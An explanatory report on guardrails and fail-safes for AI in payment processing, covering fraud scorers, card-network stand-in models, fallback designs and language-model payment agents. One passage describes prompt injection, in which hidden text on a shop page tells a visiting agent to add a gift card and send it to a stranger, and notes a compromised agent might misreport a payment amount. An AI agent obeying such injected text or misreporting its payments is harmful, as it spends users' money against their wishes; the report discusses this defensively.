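# Guardrails and fail-safe mechanisms for AI in payment processing

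## Where AI sits in a payment and what can go wrong

Payment processing is the exchange of messages and money that carries out a customer's instruction to pay a seller. Banks, card networks and payment companies now use AI to make some of the decisions in that exchange. Some models estimate whether a payment is fraudulent. Others approve or decline card payments while the customer's bank is offline, and software agents built on language models have begun to buy things for people and companies. Any of these systems can behave unexpectedly, and a wrong decision can move money within seconds.

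A *guardrail* is a constraint outside the AI component that limits what its output can cause, such as a ceiling of $200 on any purchase an agent makes. It applies all the time, even when the component seems to be working properly. A *fail-safe mechanism* puts the payment system into a chosen, tolerable state when the component fails. For instance, a short list of fixed rules can take over when a fraud model stops responding. How much either of them matters depends largely on how easily someone can undo a bad payment.

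### A $100 card purchase

Suppose a customer buys a $100 pair of shoes from an online shop. At checkout, the shop sends a payment request with the card details to its processor, the company that handles its card payments. The request then goes through the acquirer (the shop's bank for card payments) and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that issued the customer's card. The request must include the card number, expiry date and amount, according to Increase, a provider of banking software, and the issuer immediately approves or declines it.

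This step, authorisation, lasts a few seconds and moves no money, according to *Card authorization explained* by the payment company Stripe. The issuer only puts a hold on $100 of the customer's balance or credit. The shop then captures the payment, meaning it requests the held money, either immediately or some days later. Most authorisations expire in five to ten days, and since April 2024 Visa has in most cases allowed ten calendar days between authorisation and clearing for online sales, as the processor Checkout.com told its merchants in *Visa update*. In clearing, the shop's side sends a batch of approved payments to the network, which sorts them and forwards them to the issuers. Settlement, the transfer of funds between the banks, typically follows within one to three business days, according to Stripe's *How credit card transaction processing works*.

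In a card payment, the money therefore moves a day or more after approval, and it can still be returned after that. The terms "void" and "refund" in the table follow *How cards work*, documentation from the payment provider Hello Clever.

| State of the $100 | Who can stop or undo the payment | How |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer has not answered yet | Shop, processor or issuer | Refuses the payment; no money has moved |
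| The issuer has approved and holds the $100 | Shop | Voids the payment, which releases the hold |
| The banks have settled | Shop | Refunds the customer, which can take a few days |
| The banks have settled and the shop will not refund | Customer, through the issuer | Disputes the payment |

Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require every acquirer and merchant to support a full reversal when a technical problem prevents the acquirer from completing a payment.

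The dispute in the last row is better known as a chargeback. According to Visa's 2024 guidelines for merchants, the customer complains to the issuer, the issuer sends the payment back to the acquirer, and the acquirer takes the amount out of the merchant's account if the complaint is valid. The merchant may contest the chargeback with evidence. If that fails, the merchant bears the loss, or the acquirer does if the merchant's account is empty. Valid grounds include fraud, a missing authorisation, a processing error such as a wrong amount or a duplicate charge, and goods that never arrived. The time limits can be long. In 2021, Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* gave issuers up to 120 days from the expected delivery date, within a maximum of 540 days from processing, when a merchant had gone bankrupt without delivering.

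A card payment is reversible mainly from the customer's side. A shop that ships a $100 pair of shoes to a thief can lose both the shoes and the payment, and may not find out until long after the parcel has gone.

### The same $100 by instant transfer

An instant bank transfer has almost none of this slack. The US central bank runs FedNow, one of the country's two main instant payment systems, around the clock. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) set out the sequence. The customer's bank sends a payment order, and FedNow validates it and passes it to the shop's bank, which accepts or rejects it. If the shop's bank accepts, FedNow debits the customer's bank's account at the Federal Reserve and credits the shop's bank's account, and at that moment the payment is final. All of this must happen within 20 seconds, according to Lead Bank, a US bank that sells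 access to the system. eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), a federal regulation, requires a bank that accepts the payment to then credit the payee immediately.

Afterwards, the sending bank can only ask for the money back. It should send its request within 60 days, unless it is reporting fraud, which has no such limit. The receiving bank may return the money, return part of it or refuse. According to Lead Bank's documentation, neither FedNow nor RTP, its privately run counterpart, supports reversals. Both carry payments of up to $10 million.

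FedNow does have one way to delay crediting a payee. A receiving bank with reasonable cause to believe that the payee is not entitled to the money can "accept without posting". The funds move between the banks with finality, but the receiving bank does not credit the payee's account while it investigates, normally until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day. Only the receiving bank can do this, so a payer whose software has just made a mistake cannot count on it.

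### Three AI components on the path

A *fraud scorer* is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. In the shoe purchase, it runs at the processor. It compares signals about the payment, the customer and the device with patterns from past payments, and weights them into a single score, according to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*. A separate rule turns the score into an action. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023, reports that the company's scorer, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, after which the payment goes through, stops, or goes to extra security checks.

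By that account, roughly 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that would mean about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked by mistake. At these rates, a small shift in the scores can block many legitimate payments or let through many fraudulent ones.

The *stand-in model* works inside the card network. When an issuer cannot be reached, the card network approves or declines payments on its behalf, which is called stand-in processing. For decades this service ran on fixed rules that each issuer set in advance. In October 2020 Visa launched a neural network for stand-in processing, described in its *Smarter STIP*. The model approves or declines each payment, aiming to match the decision the issuer would have made. Visa stresses that this is not a fraud model, since most declines come from activity limits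 or a low balance. Stand-in processing takes milliseconds, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*. Mastercard requires issuers to use its own stand-in service and holds them liable for every payment it approves.

A *payment agent* is a system built on a language model that can start a payment, refund or purchase through a software tool. It acts at the start of the payment path, before any checkout, and outputs a payment request with a payee and an amount. Card and transfer processes set no deadline for the agent's decision, because their time limits start only when the agent sends the request. There may be no checkout page. In x402, a protocol that the crypto company Coinbase started, a website can answer an agent's request with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent then pays and repeats its request.

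Agents vary in how much freedom they have. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, distinguishes four levels. At the lowest level, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it makes pre-approved types of payment within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At the third, it acts within a policy, and people review it periodically. At the fourth, it manages money with no human oversight of individual transactions.

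What can go wrong depends on where the AI sits in the payment. A fraud scorer can only pass or stop payments that someone else has started, and a card payment it wrongly passes still needs the issuer's approval. An agent creates payments itself, using the customer's credentials.

### Five kinds of unexpected behaviour

The simplest failure is an answer that comes too late or not at all. Visa reports that on 15 February 2019, a large processor based in Canada spent eight hours in stand-in processing, and all 600,000 of its payments were declined. This was an ordinary outage under the old fixed rules and involved no AI, but a fraud scorer that misses its 100-millisecond limit leaves the processor in a similar position, because the customer is waiting and something has to decide without the score.

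An answer that arrives on time but rests on missing or stale data is in some ways worse than a late one. One of Radar's signals is the number of cards previously seen at an internet address, since a high count may point to someone trying out stolen cards. If the database behind that count goes down and the software fills in a zero, the scorer will return a normal-looking low score for a thief's $100 purchase. A milder problem can arise when a merchant changes payment provider. Stripe's *AI in payment processing* warns that the merchant may start with a "cold" model that has not yet adjusted to the merchant's transactions.

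A model trained on good data can still become outdated as conditions drift from those it learned. Stripe's engineers saw fraud change from mostly stolen-card purchases to a growing mix that includes card testing, in which criminals make many payments in quick succession to find out which stolen numbers work. A model trained only on the older pattern could let these payments through. Visa cautions that some models look very accurate in development and then deteriorate quickly. Drift produces no error message, and the first hard evidence of missed fraud is often chargebacks, which arrive late.

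The agent can also make its own mistakes, such as paying $1,000 instead of $100, paying a shop with a similar name, or placing the same order twice. Duplicate payments are easy to make on an instant rail. A bank that gets no response from FedNow should wait at least 25 seconds, ask for the payment's status, and resend with the same message number only if FedNow has no record of it. FedNow checks that each number is unique, so an accidental second copy of a payment fails. But if an agent assumes the first payment failed and orders another under a new number, the second transfer is also valid, and the customer pays $200 for a $100 order. A wrong payee may also go undetected. Under the regulation in eCFR, a Reserve Bank that is unaware of a mismatch may rely on the number that identifies the receiving bank even if the order names a different bank, and it has no duty to look for the discrepancy.

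Cards offer more protection, though perhaps less than the list of chargeback grounds suggests. "Duplicate processing" covers errors in handling a transaction, and a shop that receives two orders from an AI agent and charges for both has made no such error.

The last kind is manipulation by an outsider. Fraudsters have always tried to look ordinary to a scorer, for example by opening many accounts with throwaway email addresses. The characteristic attack on agents is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. The page for the $100 shoes might contain instructions, invisible to a person, for any visiting agent to add a gift card and send it to a stranger's address. A language model receives both its user's wishes and the shop's page as text, and it may follow the wrong one. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers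 have long studied payments by software agents, but they see the combination with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks in plain language as new. They draw on 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports to derive twelve routes by which a compromise in one layer of such a system harms another, such as a prompt injection that ends in an unauthorised transfer. They mark some of the routes as speculative and give no frequencies, so the list is a guide only to what is possible.

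### Open, closed, and outside

When a check is unavailable, a payment system can *fail open* and let payments through, or *fail closed* and refuse them. FedNow fails closed, rejecting a payment if the receiving bank has not replied within the time limit. Address checks on card payments can fail open. An online shop can ask the card issuer to compare the customer's billing address with the issuer's records. If the shop is told that the issuer is unavailable, it may still complete an authorised sale, and Visa gives the shop's acquirer grounds to respond to a later dispute.

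Either choice works only if the mechanism that carries it out still works when the AI component fails, so a guardrail must not depend on the component it constrains. For example, an agent's prompt may include the instruction "never spend more than $100". The model that has to follow this instruction also reads the shop's page, so a prompt injection that takes over the agent can override the limit too. A spending check, which is fixed code between the agent and its payment tool, reads the amount from the payment request itself and blocks a $1,000 payment regardless of the model's input or reasoning. It should not take the amount from the agent's summary, since a compromised or mistaken agent may well report $100 when the request is for $1,000.

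A subtler version of this mistake can occur with fraud scorers. An alarm set to go off when risk scores rise will stay silent if missing data push all the scores down. A backup model that reads the same broken database as the main model will also be wrong, even if the two run on separate code.

FedNow's own validation has the required independence. Before the receiving bank sees a transfer, FedNow compares the amount with the network's limit, or a lower one the sending bank has chosen, regardless of what software composed the order. That independence also restricts what the check can catch. It rejects an oversized transfer but would not stop a $100 payment to the wrong person.

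## Choosing what happens when the AI fails

When its fraud scorer stops responding, a payment processor can approve the payment (fail open), decline it (fail closed), hold it for review, or ask the payer for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. The processor has to choose among these in advance, because a customer at a checkout will not wait while staff decide. The best choice depends on the amount, how likely fraud is at that moment, and whether the money can be recovered.

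### The approve-or-decline rule

Approving and declining each carry an expected loss, and the rule is to pick the smaller one. Let V be the amount of the payment and p the probability that it is fraudulent. Let m be the margin that the deciding company earns, as a share of the amount, and g the cost of annoying a good customer, who may complain or shop elsewhere. Approving a fraudulent payment loses V, so approving has an expected cost of pV. Declining a good payment loses the margin and the goodwill, so declining has an expected cost of (1 − p)(mV + g). The company should therefore approve when

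pV < (1 − p)(mV + g).

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)V gives p/(1 − p) < m + g/V. The left side is the number of frauds per good payment, and the right side is the number the company can tolerate.

With a margin of 2% and a goodwill cost of $3, the right side for a $100 payment is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, or five frauds per 100 good payments, so the break-even p is 4.8%. For a $2,000 payment, it is 0.02 + 0.0015 = 0.0215, and the break-even p is 2.1%. The break-even p is lower for the larger payment because the $3 goodwill cost is a much smaller fraction of it.

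One policy for all amounts will therefore be wrong for some of them. If p is 3%, approving a $100 payment costs $3 on average and declining it costs $4.85, so the company should approve. For a $2,000 payment, approving costs $60 and declining costs about $42, so it should decline.

The rule treats all of V as lost, which overstates the danger when someone can still undo the payment. A shop can do this with a card payment it has not yet captured. Suppose the shop delays shipping until the scorer is working again, and the late score catches four frauds in five. Only a fifth of V is then at risk, and the break-even p rises to 20% for $100 and 9.7% for $2,000. An instant transfer allows no such later check, so all of V stays at risk. The sending bank may also earn no percentage of the amount. With m at zero, the break-even p is 2.9% for a $100 transfer and 0.15% for a $2,000 one.

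### Holding the payment or asking for proof

If a review costs $5 in staff time and always reaches the right answer, it is worth doing only when approving and declining would both cost more than $5. That never happens with the $100 card payment, because declining it costs at most $5. For the $2,000 payment at its break-even point, either choice costs about $42, so a review saves about $37. Staff can review a card payment after it is approved, while the hold lasts, but they have to review a payment on an instant rail before the bank sends the order.

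Asking for proof of identity is cheaper than declining a payment, but some good customers give up and some fraudsters pass, perhaps because they have taken over the customer's phone. Suppose one good customer in ten gives up and one fraudster in five passes. If the chance of fraud, p, is 0.1%, asking for proof on a $100 payment costs about 50 cents on average, while approving it costs 10 cents. If p is 5%, asking costs about $1.48, while approving or declining costs close to $5. Asking for proof is therefore a good default during an attack, but not when fraud is rare.

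Checking a user's identity does little against a payment agent's mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong item, its user will still pass any identity check. It is more useful to ask the user whether they want to pay this amount to this payee.

### Why the average fraud rate misleads

At the fraud rate of about 0.1% that Stripe's engineers reported, the rule strongly favours failing open. Approving a $100 card payment without a score costs 10 cents on average, while declining it costs about $5. For a $2,000 payment, the figures are $2 and about $43. By this measure, declining every payment during an outage, as happened to the 600,000 payments in Visa's Canadian example, looks far too cautious.

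But a fraud rate measured while the scorer is working reflects what criminals attempt against a working scorer. Once some of them notice that payments that used to fail now go through, they will send more, and probably larger ones. A processor that handles 10,000 good $100 payments in an hour would normally see about ten fraudulent ones as well. Five hundred fraudulent payments would be enough to reverse the decision, or about 215 if they were for $2,000 each. Card testers already send payments in rapid bursts, so a single group with a script could plausibly send that many.

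Ordinary growth in fraud is far too small to change the $100 decision, which flips only if fraud rises nearly fiftyfold. The ECB (2025), the euro area's central bank, put the value of fraudulent transactions at €4.2 billion in 2024, up a fifth from €3.5 billion a year earlier. The danger comes from the outage itself, and nobody can estimate it from last year's average.

A processor that fails open therefore needs to limit how long it does so and how much money it lets through. If it approves at most $50,000 of unscored payments before switching to a stricter response, it cannot lose more than $50,000 in principal, whatever happens to p. It can also monitor attempts per minute, which it can count without the scorer, and use a circuit breaker to switch early if that number jumps.

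### PayPal in August 2025

In August 2025, PayPal's filter reportedly let unscreened direct debits through, and within days German banks blocked good and bad ones alike. In a direct debit, the payee's side collects money from the payer's bank account.

PayPal has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson acknowledged a temporary service interruption that affected "certain transactions". On 29 August the company apologised and promised merchants full payment for legitimate transactions, but did not comment on the cause (More and Kraemer, 2025, *PayPal says it is working with German banks after widespread payment disruption*). It later blamed a "human programming error" that took effect with an update, according to the German technology site heise online in *Paypal disruptions*. PayPal also told the site that the trouble had affected fewer than 5% of its roughly 30 million active users in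 Germany, or up to 1.5 million people. In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said the disruption had reduced growth in transaction margin by 1.5 percentage points, largely through provisions for losses.

The €10 billion figure comes from the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which did not specify its sources. It reported that PayPal's security system had failed completely or largely late in the previous week, and that banks blocked more than €10 billion of payments on Monday 25 August. An anonymous banking source gave Reuters a much wider range, from hundreds of millions to billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. The German savings banks' association said on the record that unauthorised direct debits from PayPal had significantly affected payments throughout Europe. Payments between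 PayPal and the savings banks ran normally again from Tuesday morning, according to it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe*.

*Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), a review by the accounting firm KPMG, does not name the provider but describes an event that closely matches PayPal's, with filters down from Friday evening to Monday morning. KPMG gives more than €10 billion as the value of unchecked debits that reached the banks, whereas the newspaper gave it as the value the banks blocked. Some single debits were for several hundred million euros. The banks' own monitoring looked mainly for odd behaviour by individual customers, and at most banks nobody reviewed alerts over the weekend. When the banks saw the problem, they blocked everything from the provider.

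Neither PayPal nor any of these reports attributes the failure to an AI model, but the filter did the same job as a fraud scorer, so the consequences of losing it are relevant. It is less clear whether criminals exploited the failure. KPMG presents only a conceivable scenario, which starts with a test transfer and ends with a mass of debits from fake and compromised accounts.

The harm to good payments is better documented. The retailer Otto suspended PayPal as a payment method, and the bank Helaba checked individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. heise online's *Paypal problems still not over* reports that customers whose banks had rejected debits between 25 and 27 August found shortfalls in their PayPal accounts. PayPal later credited affected customers with €10 each, at an estimated cost of up to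 €15 million, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions: Affected customers will receive credit*.

That credit is a rough check on the $3 goodwill cost (g) in the worked example. If g were 10 instead of 3, in either currency, the break-even p would rise from 4.8% to 10.7% for a payment of 100, but only from 2.1% to 2.4% for one of 2,000. The credit probably overstates the cost of a single decline, because it compensated for days of trouble.

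There were options between passing every debit and refusing every debit. A fixed limit would have stopped a consumer debit of several hundred million euros without any model. KPMG recommends rules for implausibly large amounts, and says banks lacked adequate checks for sudden surges from one submitter. PayPal might also have held the debits until its filter was working. Customers don't wait at the checkout for a direct debit to clear, so a delay of a few days would probably have done much less harm than the blockade.

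### When billing breaks under x402

The argument for failing closed is stronger when the buyer is software. Under x402, the protocol that lets an agent pay a website directly, a service called a facilitator checks the agent's payment and then collects it on a blockchain. Some sellers deliver between those two steps. For example, an AI service that charges by the length of its answer cannot calculate the price until the answer is finished. If the collection then fails, the seller has delivered the answer without being paid.

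Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested what happens when requests arrive faster than the billing service accepts them. In one burst of 50 requests, the seller's system delivered all 50 answers but collected payment for only five. The billing limit, meant to protect the system from overload, caused the seller to give away the other 45 answers.

They recommend a "failure-closed" design, in which the system reserves billing capacity before any work begins. If collecting payment looks likely to fail, the system refuses the request at once. Overload then leads to "denial of service, not denial of payment". The drawback is that someone can keep honest buyers out by flooding the system.

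The approve-or-decline rule supports them here, with p as the probability that the seller goes unpaid. An agent that is refused can try again later, so the goodwill cost g is close to zero. Even with a seller's margin of 50%, the break-even p is 33%, and 90% of requests in the test burst went unpaid. The calculation would change if each refusal lost a human customer, because a $3 goodwill cost is far larger than a one-cent sale.

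Ling and colleagues built a different set of defences and did not measure the failure-closed design on its own. None of 500 attack trials against these defences succeeded. One defence collects payment at intervals during a long answer and stops at the first failure, which limits the loss to a tenth of a cent per interruption. This is a compromise between the two policies, since the seller extends a very small amount of credit and then fails closed. Together, the defences added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request.

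It is uncertain how many sellers are exposed. Ling and colleagues could identify only 39 services in a public registry that probably deliver before collecting payment, and their loose upper bound is 1,748 of 4,933. These counts describe risky configurations, not thefts. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a separate analysis of working facilitators, also found widespread breaches of security rules, with serious failures in both checking and collecting payments.

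### Safe responses by case

The table applies the rule to a fraud scorer that has stopped returning scores, first at the usual fraud rate of 0.1% and then during an attack that raises it to 5%. The card purchases are for goods that the shop holds until the delayed score arrives, so a fifth of the amount is at risk. The instant transfers put the whole amount at risk and earn no margin. The costs of review and proof are those assumed above. All of these inputs are illustrative, and a company would have to use its own.

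The last four rows cover failures where nobody can sensibly estimate p or where the right response does not depend on the amount. A score based on missing data is no more useful than a missing score. When a spending check returns no result, the agent can wait.

| Failure | Payment | Approve | Decline | Review | Ask for proof | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer silent, fraud at 0.1% | $100 card | $0.02 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 | Approve |
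| | $2,000 card | $0.40 | $42.96 | $5.00 | $4.38 | Approve, and ship only after a late score |
| | $100 instant transfer | $0.10 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $0.32 | Approve, up to a total limit |
| | $2,000 instant transfer | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $0.70 | Ask for proof before sending |
| Scorer silent, fraud at 5% | $100 card | $1.00 | $4.75 | $5.00 | $0.68 | Ask for proof |
| | $2,000 card | $20.00 | $40.85 | $5.00 | $8.09 | Review before shipping |
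| | $100 instant transfer | $5.00 | $2.85 | $5.00 | $1.29 | Ask for proof before sending |
| | $2,000 instant transfer | $100.00 | $2.85 | $5.00 | $20.29 | Decline |
| Score rests on missing data | Any | – | – | – | – | Discard the score and use the rows above |
| Spending check silent | Any agent payment | – | – | – | – | Refuse; the agent checks the payment's status before trying again |
| Agent possibly manipulated | Any agent payment | – | – | – | – | Hold, and ask the user through a channel the agent does not control |
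| Billing overloaded | One-cent x402 request | – | – | – | – | Refuse before doing the work |

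## Fallback models and rules for fraud scoring

A *fallback model* scores payments when the main model cannot. It is either simpler than the main model or uses different input data. Even a weak score separates some suspicious payments from ordinary ones, which approving or declining every payment cannot do. But a fallback helps only if it can run without the component that failed, such as a data feed or the main model's server.

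### Trustly's three layers

Trustly moves payments directly between bank accounts. Its fraud models use account data that the customer's bank shares through open banking. The company connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, and any of them can stop supplying data without warning. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how Trustly backs up its main model in three layers. The design covers four failures: missing data, corrupted data, a model that does not respond, and a model that responds too late.

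The first layer deals with missing or faulty data. Trustly trains a separate version of the model without each important group of data, such as account balances. If a bank stops supplying balances, the software sends the payment to the version trained without them. Polleti and colleagues prefer this to training one model to tolerate gaps, because the team can measure each version's accuracy in advance, whereas nobody can predict how badly a model will do when it loses data it relies on. The switch works only after a person or monitoring software has flagged the data as faulty. Corrupted data is harder to detect than missing data, since a wrong balance looks much like a right one.

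Retries form the second layer. If the model service is briefly slow or unavailable, the software can call it again. For each payment, it decides whether to retry based on the payment's details, the chance that another call would also fail, and the extra time the call would take.

The last layer is a small model embedded in the application server, the program that handles the payment. It uses fewer signals and little memory. Because it needs no separate model service, Trustly can still score payments with it when only the application server is running.

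These fallbacks are less accurate than the main model. Polleti and colleagues compare them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. The curve plots precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, against recall, the share of frauds that the model flags. Flagging more payments raises recall but usually lowers precision. The largest gap between the main model and a version trained without some of the data was 9.09%, while the gap for the embedded model was 58.06%.

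These gaps are probably relative. If so, and if the main model's area were 0.60, the weakest first-layer model would have an area of about 0.55 and the embedded model about 0.25. Random scoring would give an area roughly equal to the fraud rate, or 0.001 when one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so even the embedded model would be far better than chance.

Less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume depends on the embedded model, so Trustly probably had no long outage of its model service in the period it measured. If that service were down for one hour in a year, about 0.01% of the year's payments would depend on the embedded model, a thousand times the reported share. Those payments would also all arrive within that hour, when criminals might be sending more fraudulent ones.

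Each fallback model also needs its own cut-off. A break-even point, such as the earlier 4.8% for a $100 card payment, is useful only if the scores are accurate probabilities. A model trained on less data may spread its scores differently, so 48 in 1,000 payments with a score of 4.8% may not turn out to be fraudulent. Before relying on a fallback, the company should compare its scores with the outcomes of past payments and adjust the scores to match.

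### How many fallback models to keep

Several groups of data can fail at once, so a company might want a model for every combination of groups that could remain available. With N groups, there are 2^N combinations, because each model either uses or omits each group. Excluding the main model, which uses every group, and the combination with no data leaves 2^N − 2 possible fallback models.

Polleti and colleagues give the number as N!, which is incorrect. N! is the number of ways to order N groups, but order doesn't affect a model's inputs. Their example has three groups, for which both formulas give 6. For four groups, the correct number is 14, but their formula gives 24. For ten, the correct number is 1,022, but their formula gives more than 3.6 million. Even 1,022 models are far more than a team would want to train, test and maintain.

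The smallest set that covers every combination has N models, each using a single group, because no other model can run when only one group of data is available. However, models with so little data may perform poorly. Trustly's first layer also has one model per group, but each model uses every group except one. Those models are likely to be more accurate, but with three or more groups, every model is missing some of its data if two groups fail together.

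A company can choose between these extremes by looking at which failures happen most often. Suppose a scorer uses bank data, device data and the details of the payment. In past outages, the bank data failed alone 70% of the time, the device data failed alone 15% of the time, and both failed together 10% of the time. The payment details were missing in the other 5%. A model that uses only payment details could run in 95% of these outages. Adding device data would make the model more accurate, but it could then run in only 70%.

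Polleti and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance, meaning a difference in accuracy small enough to ignore. If the accuracy of the two models in this example differs by less than the tolerance, the company needs only the simpler one. If the device data improve accuracy by more than that, it should keep both models and use the more accurate one whenever it can. A third model using bank data and payment details would improve decisions in the 15% of outages that affect only device data.

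For larger numbers of groups, Polleti and colleagues point to the standard maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a fixed number of models so that as many outages as possible have an acceptable fallback. A simple method is to keep adding the model that covers the most outages not yet covered. This is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Weighting each outage by the money at stake would make the result more useful for payments.

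### Fitting retries into the time limit

Polleti and colleagues give an example in which the program requesting a score stops waiting after 300 milliseconds, and each call to the main model times out after 100. If the first call and two retries all time out, they use the full 300 milliseconds and leave no time to run a fallback model.

The company can drop the second retry, which leaves 100 milliseconds for the fallback. Or it can start the fallback in parallel with the first call and keep the score ready.

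A second retry usually gains little. Suppose 2% of calls time out, independently of one another. Out of a million payments, 20,000 would have no score after the first call, 400 after one retry and 8 after two. The second retry therefore gets the main model's score for 392 more payments but leaves 8 with no score. If a weaker fallback model scores the 400 instead, and answers in time, every payment gets a score.

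Timeouts tend to occur in clusters. Trustly's request volumes jump on weekends with American football games because it has customers in the gaming industry. If an overloaded service fails to answer half of all calls in time, a policy of two retries increases the number of calls by 75%. If it answers none in time, the number triples. Retries suit brief, isolated delays, and the software should stop making them when the whole service is overloaded.

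Shortening the timeout to 50 milliseconds would allow more attempts, but it would also cut off calls that were about to succeed. Polleti and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose a retry policy, but they do not test different policies.

Running every fallback in parallel avoids the timing problem, but it repeats the full workload to cover a few payments. Polleti and colleagues suggest doing so only for high-value payments, since the loss from a missed fraud grows with the amount.

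Requesting a fraud score twice is safer than sending a payment twice, because scoring moves no money. The software must still avoid counting the repeated request as a second purchase attempt. Otherwise, a customer whose first request timed out could look like someone testing a stolen card.

Systems with longer deadlines can wait longer between retries. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud scorer developed at the Royal Bank of Canada for cheques that businesses deposit after hours. A background program looks for failed scoring jobs every 60 seconds and retries each one up to three times, with increasing pauses. If the last attempt fails, it alerts staff. Since the bank scores a day's deposits in batches, a delay of a few minutes matters much less than it would at a checkout.

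### Visa's stand-in processing

Card networks have long needed a fallback for the issuer's entire decision, including fraud scoring, when the issuer is offline or slow to respond. Under Mastercard's rules, if the issuer misses the response deadline, the payment goes to stand-in processing or to another service the issuer has chosen.

The fixed rules in Visa's older stand-in service treated every card in the same number range alike, regardless of the cardholder's history. They could not adapt during an outage, and issuers tended to set them cautiously. On average, the rules approved 67% of payments, compared with 93% for issuers when they were online. Visa counted 101 million payments a year that an improved service could handle. If those averages applied to all of these payments, the rules were declining at least 26 million a year that issuers would have approved.

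Two outages in early 2019 helped persuade Visa to replace the rules with a model. On 17 January, one of the largest banks in Latin America spent three hours in stand-in processing. Visa reports 200,000 declined payments and a 49% approval rate. The second outage, in Canada, came a month later and involved 600,000 payments. Issuers would have approved about 558,000 of them at the usual rate.

Visa trained its neural network on six months of transactions, including billions that issuers had decided themselves. Past outages were poor training data because they had too few payments and no reliable record of what the issuers would have decided. The network processes a card's past transactions in sequence, using techniques developed for language, where the meaning of a word depends on those before it. Visa has separate versions for six regions.

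Visa reports that the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a rule that approved every payment would match them about 93% of the time. The model's advantage is in the payments that issuers would decline, all of which the rule would approve. Suppose the model approves 93% of payments, as issuers do, and disagrees with them on 5%. The disagreements must then split evenly, with 2.5% of all payments wrongly approved and 2.5% wrongly declined. Of the 7% of payments that issuers decline, the model would also decline nearly two-thirds (4.5% of all payments).

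Visa tested the model for deterioration on six consecutive months of transactions. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, remained stable, and its approval rate differed from the issuers' by less than 1% on average. These results suggest that the model does not drift rapidly, at least over half a year of ordinary trading.

There is less evidence from real outages. During one at a European bank, the model's approval rate was more than 30% higher than that of the old rules for purchases made without the physical card, and 20% higher for purchases in person. These figures don't show how many of the extra approvals were right, because an offline issuer cannot supply the correct answers for comparison.

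In September 2025, Visa's product page still advertised the service to banks with "up to 95% accuracy". According to a footnote, that figure came from an internal simulation on transactions from the last quarter of 2019. Those transactions predated the pandemic's effects on how people shop.

When neither the issuer nor stand-in processing can decide, Mastercard has another layer called X-Code processing. According to *Card Network Mandates*, a guide from the card payment processor SoFi Tech Solutions, Mastercard extended this layer on 2 June 2026 to tokenised payments. These use a substitute number in place of the card number, as in many phone wallets.

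### When the fallback copies the issuer's mistakes

A model trained to imitate an issuer's decisions also imitates its mistakes, and each copied mistake raises the match rate. Suppose a fault in an issuer's fraud scorer has let card-testing payments through for months. When the issuer discovers the fault and takes its system offline for repairs, its payments go to a stand-in model trained on those months of decisions. That model may well approve the same kind of payment, in which case switching off the faulty scorer does little to stop the fraud.

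The imitation also lacks information that the issuer's own system has. The issuer can look up a customer's balance, but the model has to estimate from past transactions whether the customer can pay. A customer who emptied the account by bank transfer that morning might still appear able to pay.

Further training could make copied errors worse. When Visa announced the service in August 2020, it said the model would keep learning from live transactions and outages. This helps the model follow changes in an issuer's policy. But during an outage the model makes the decisions itself, and if engineers trained it on those decisions as examples of what issuers want, it would learn from its own errors.

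Trustly's design could have a milder version of the problem. Its fallback models use different data, but if they learn from the same record of past frauds as the main model, errors in that record will affect all of them.

Some protection can come from rules that do not depend on the issuer's past decisions, which would still work if the model making the approvals had learned the wrong patterns from those decisions. Mastercard requires stand-in processing to check the cryptogram on chip cards, a code that the chip generates for each payment and that is very hard to forge. Daily limits restrict how much stand-in processing can approve. If Mastercard detects fraud in a range of card numbers, it may decline some or all stand-in requests from that range.

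Issuers may set the daily limits higher than Mastercard's defaults but not lower, which prevents a cautious issuer from having nearly everything declined. Since the issuer is liable for these approvals, it should test the model that imitates its decisions against confirmed fraud and unpaid balances, as well as against those decisions.

### Missing and stale data

A data feed can fail while the model keeps running normally. Suppose a fraud scorer uses the number of cards tried from an internet address in the past ten minutes. The count was 2 when the feed failed. Five minutes later, a criminal has tried 40 stolen cards from that address. The table compares ways to handle the missing data.

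| Method | Count the scorer uses | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 0 | The address looks unused |
| Carry the last value forward | 2 | The address looks ordinary |
| Shrink the last value towards zero | Between 0 and 2 | The address looks quieter as time passes |
| Extend the earlier trend | About 2, if the count had been steady | The sudden attack goes unnoticed |
| Wait for fresh data | 40 | The attack is visible, if the data arrive in time |
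| Drop the count and use a fallback model | None | The score depends on other signals |

If a client's history is missing, ChequeMark enters zeros and scores the client anyway, which Xu and colleagues describe as "prioritizing availability over completeness". The bank makes deposited money available on the next business day, but a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear. A quick score is useful because a client could withdraw the money before the cheque clears.

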